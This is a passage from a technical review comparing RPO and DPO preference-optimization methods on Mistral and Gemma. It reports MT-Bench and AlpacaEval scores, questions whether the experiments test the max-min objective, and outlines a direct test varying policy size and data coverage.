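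The next table gives the other scores. MT-Bench is a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of an earlier GPT-4 version.

| Model | Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Reference | 5.09 | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Mistral | DPO | 7.28 | 21.2% | 17.3% |
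| Mistral | RPO | 7.38 | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Gemma | Reference | 7.27 | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemma | DPO | 7.69 | 15.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemma | RPO | 7.92 | 15.5% | 13.9% |

RPO scored higher than DPO in every column. On AlpacaEval, the gain was 2 to 4 percentage points with Mistral, but with Gemma it was less than 0.2 points, which is one or two of the benchmark's 805 questions.

These scores do not show whether RPO solves the max-min problem, because both RPO and DPO use implicit rewards and the experiments include no policy trained on the max-min objective with explicit rewards. The log-likelihood term could help simply because the chosen responses are good examples to imitate. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers had already added similar terms to preference losses without deriving them from a max-min objective. The one-parameter family showed that the term can also raise the expected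 reward slightly when the policy class lacks the required policy.

RPO also kept the log-probability of chosen responses higher during training, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of less overoptimization. But the added term directly increases that log-probability, so it would probably be higher whether or not the equivalence held.

They also checked whether the benchmark prompts resembled the training prompts, as their theorem for new prompts requires. They reduced 1,536-dimensional text embeddings to two dimensions and found that the prompts overlapped. Prompts that overlap in two dimensions can still differ greatly in the full embeddings, and the check does not address coverage of responses.

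### What a direct test would vary

A direct test would compare two ways of solving the same max-min problem, one with explicit rewards and one with DPO plus log-likelihood. The researchers would choose the true reward, include it in the explicit reward class, and use it to label the data. A convex reward class, such as linear rewards over fixed features, would rule out failures caused by exchanging the maximum and minimum.

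They would then enlarge the policy while keeping the explicit reward class fixed. If missing policies cause the loss, the difference between the two methods should shrink as the policy grows. DPO plus log-likelihood alone cannot show this, because a larger network changes its candidate rewards as well as its policies.

A separate experiment would keep the policy and the reward class fixed and change coverage, for instance by replacing every comparison that contains a certain kind of response with other comparisons. The researchers would measure the true expected reward and check whether each method's worst-case estimate is still a valid lower bound on the policy's true gain over the baseline. Pessimism depends on this bound, which win rates do not measure. With a small set of possible responses, they could also compute the KL-optimal policies exactly and measure how close the network comes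 to each one.

None of these studies includes such a test for a max-min objective. Swamy and colleagues varied the reward model's size for several policy sizes and found little effect, but they used the reward only to select the best of several generated summaries. This does not train a policy to match the reward, so it cannot reveal that a policy is missing from the policy class. They also varied the number of comparisons, but this does not change which kinds of responses the data source covers.

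The summarization experiment by Fisch and colleagues comes closer for a pessimistic objective, but they varied only the length bias in the labeled pairs. They did not remove particular kinds of response or vary the size of the policy.
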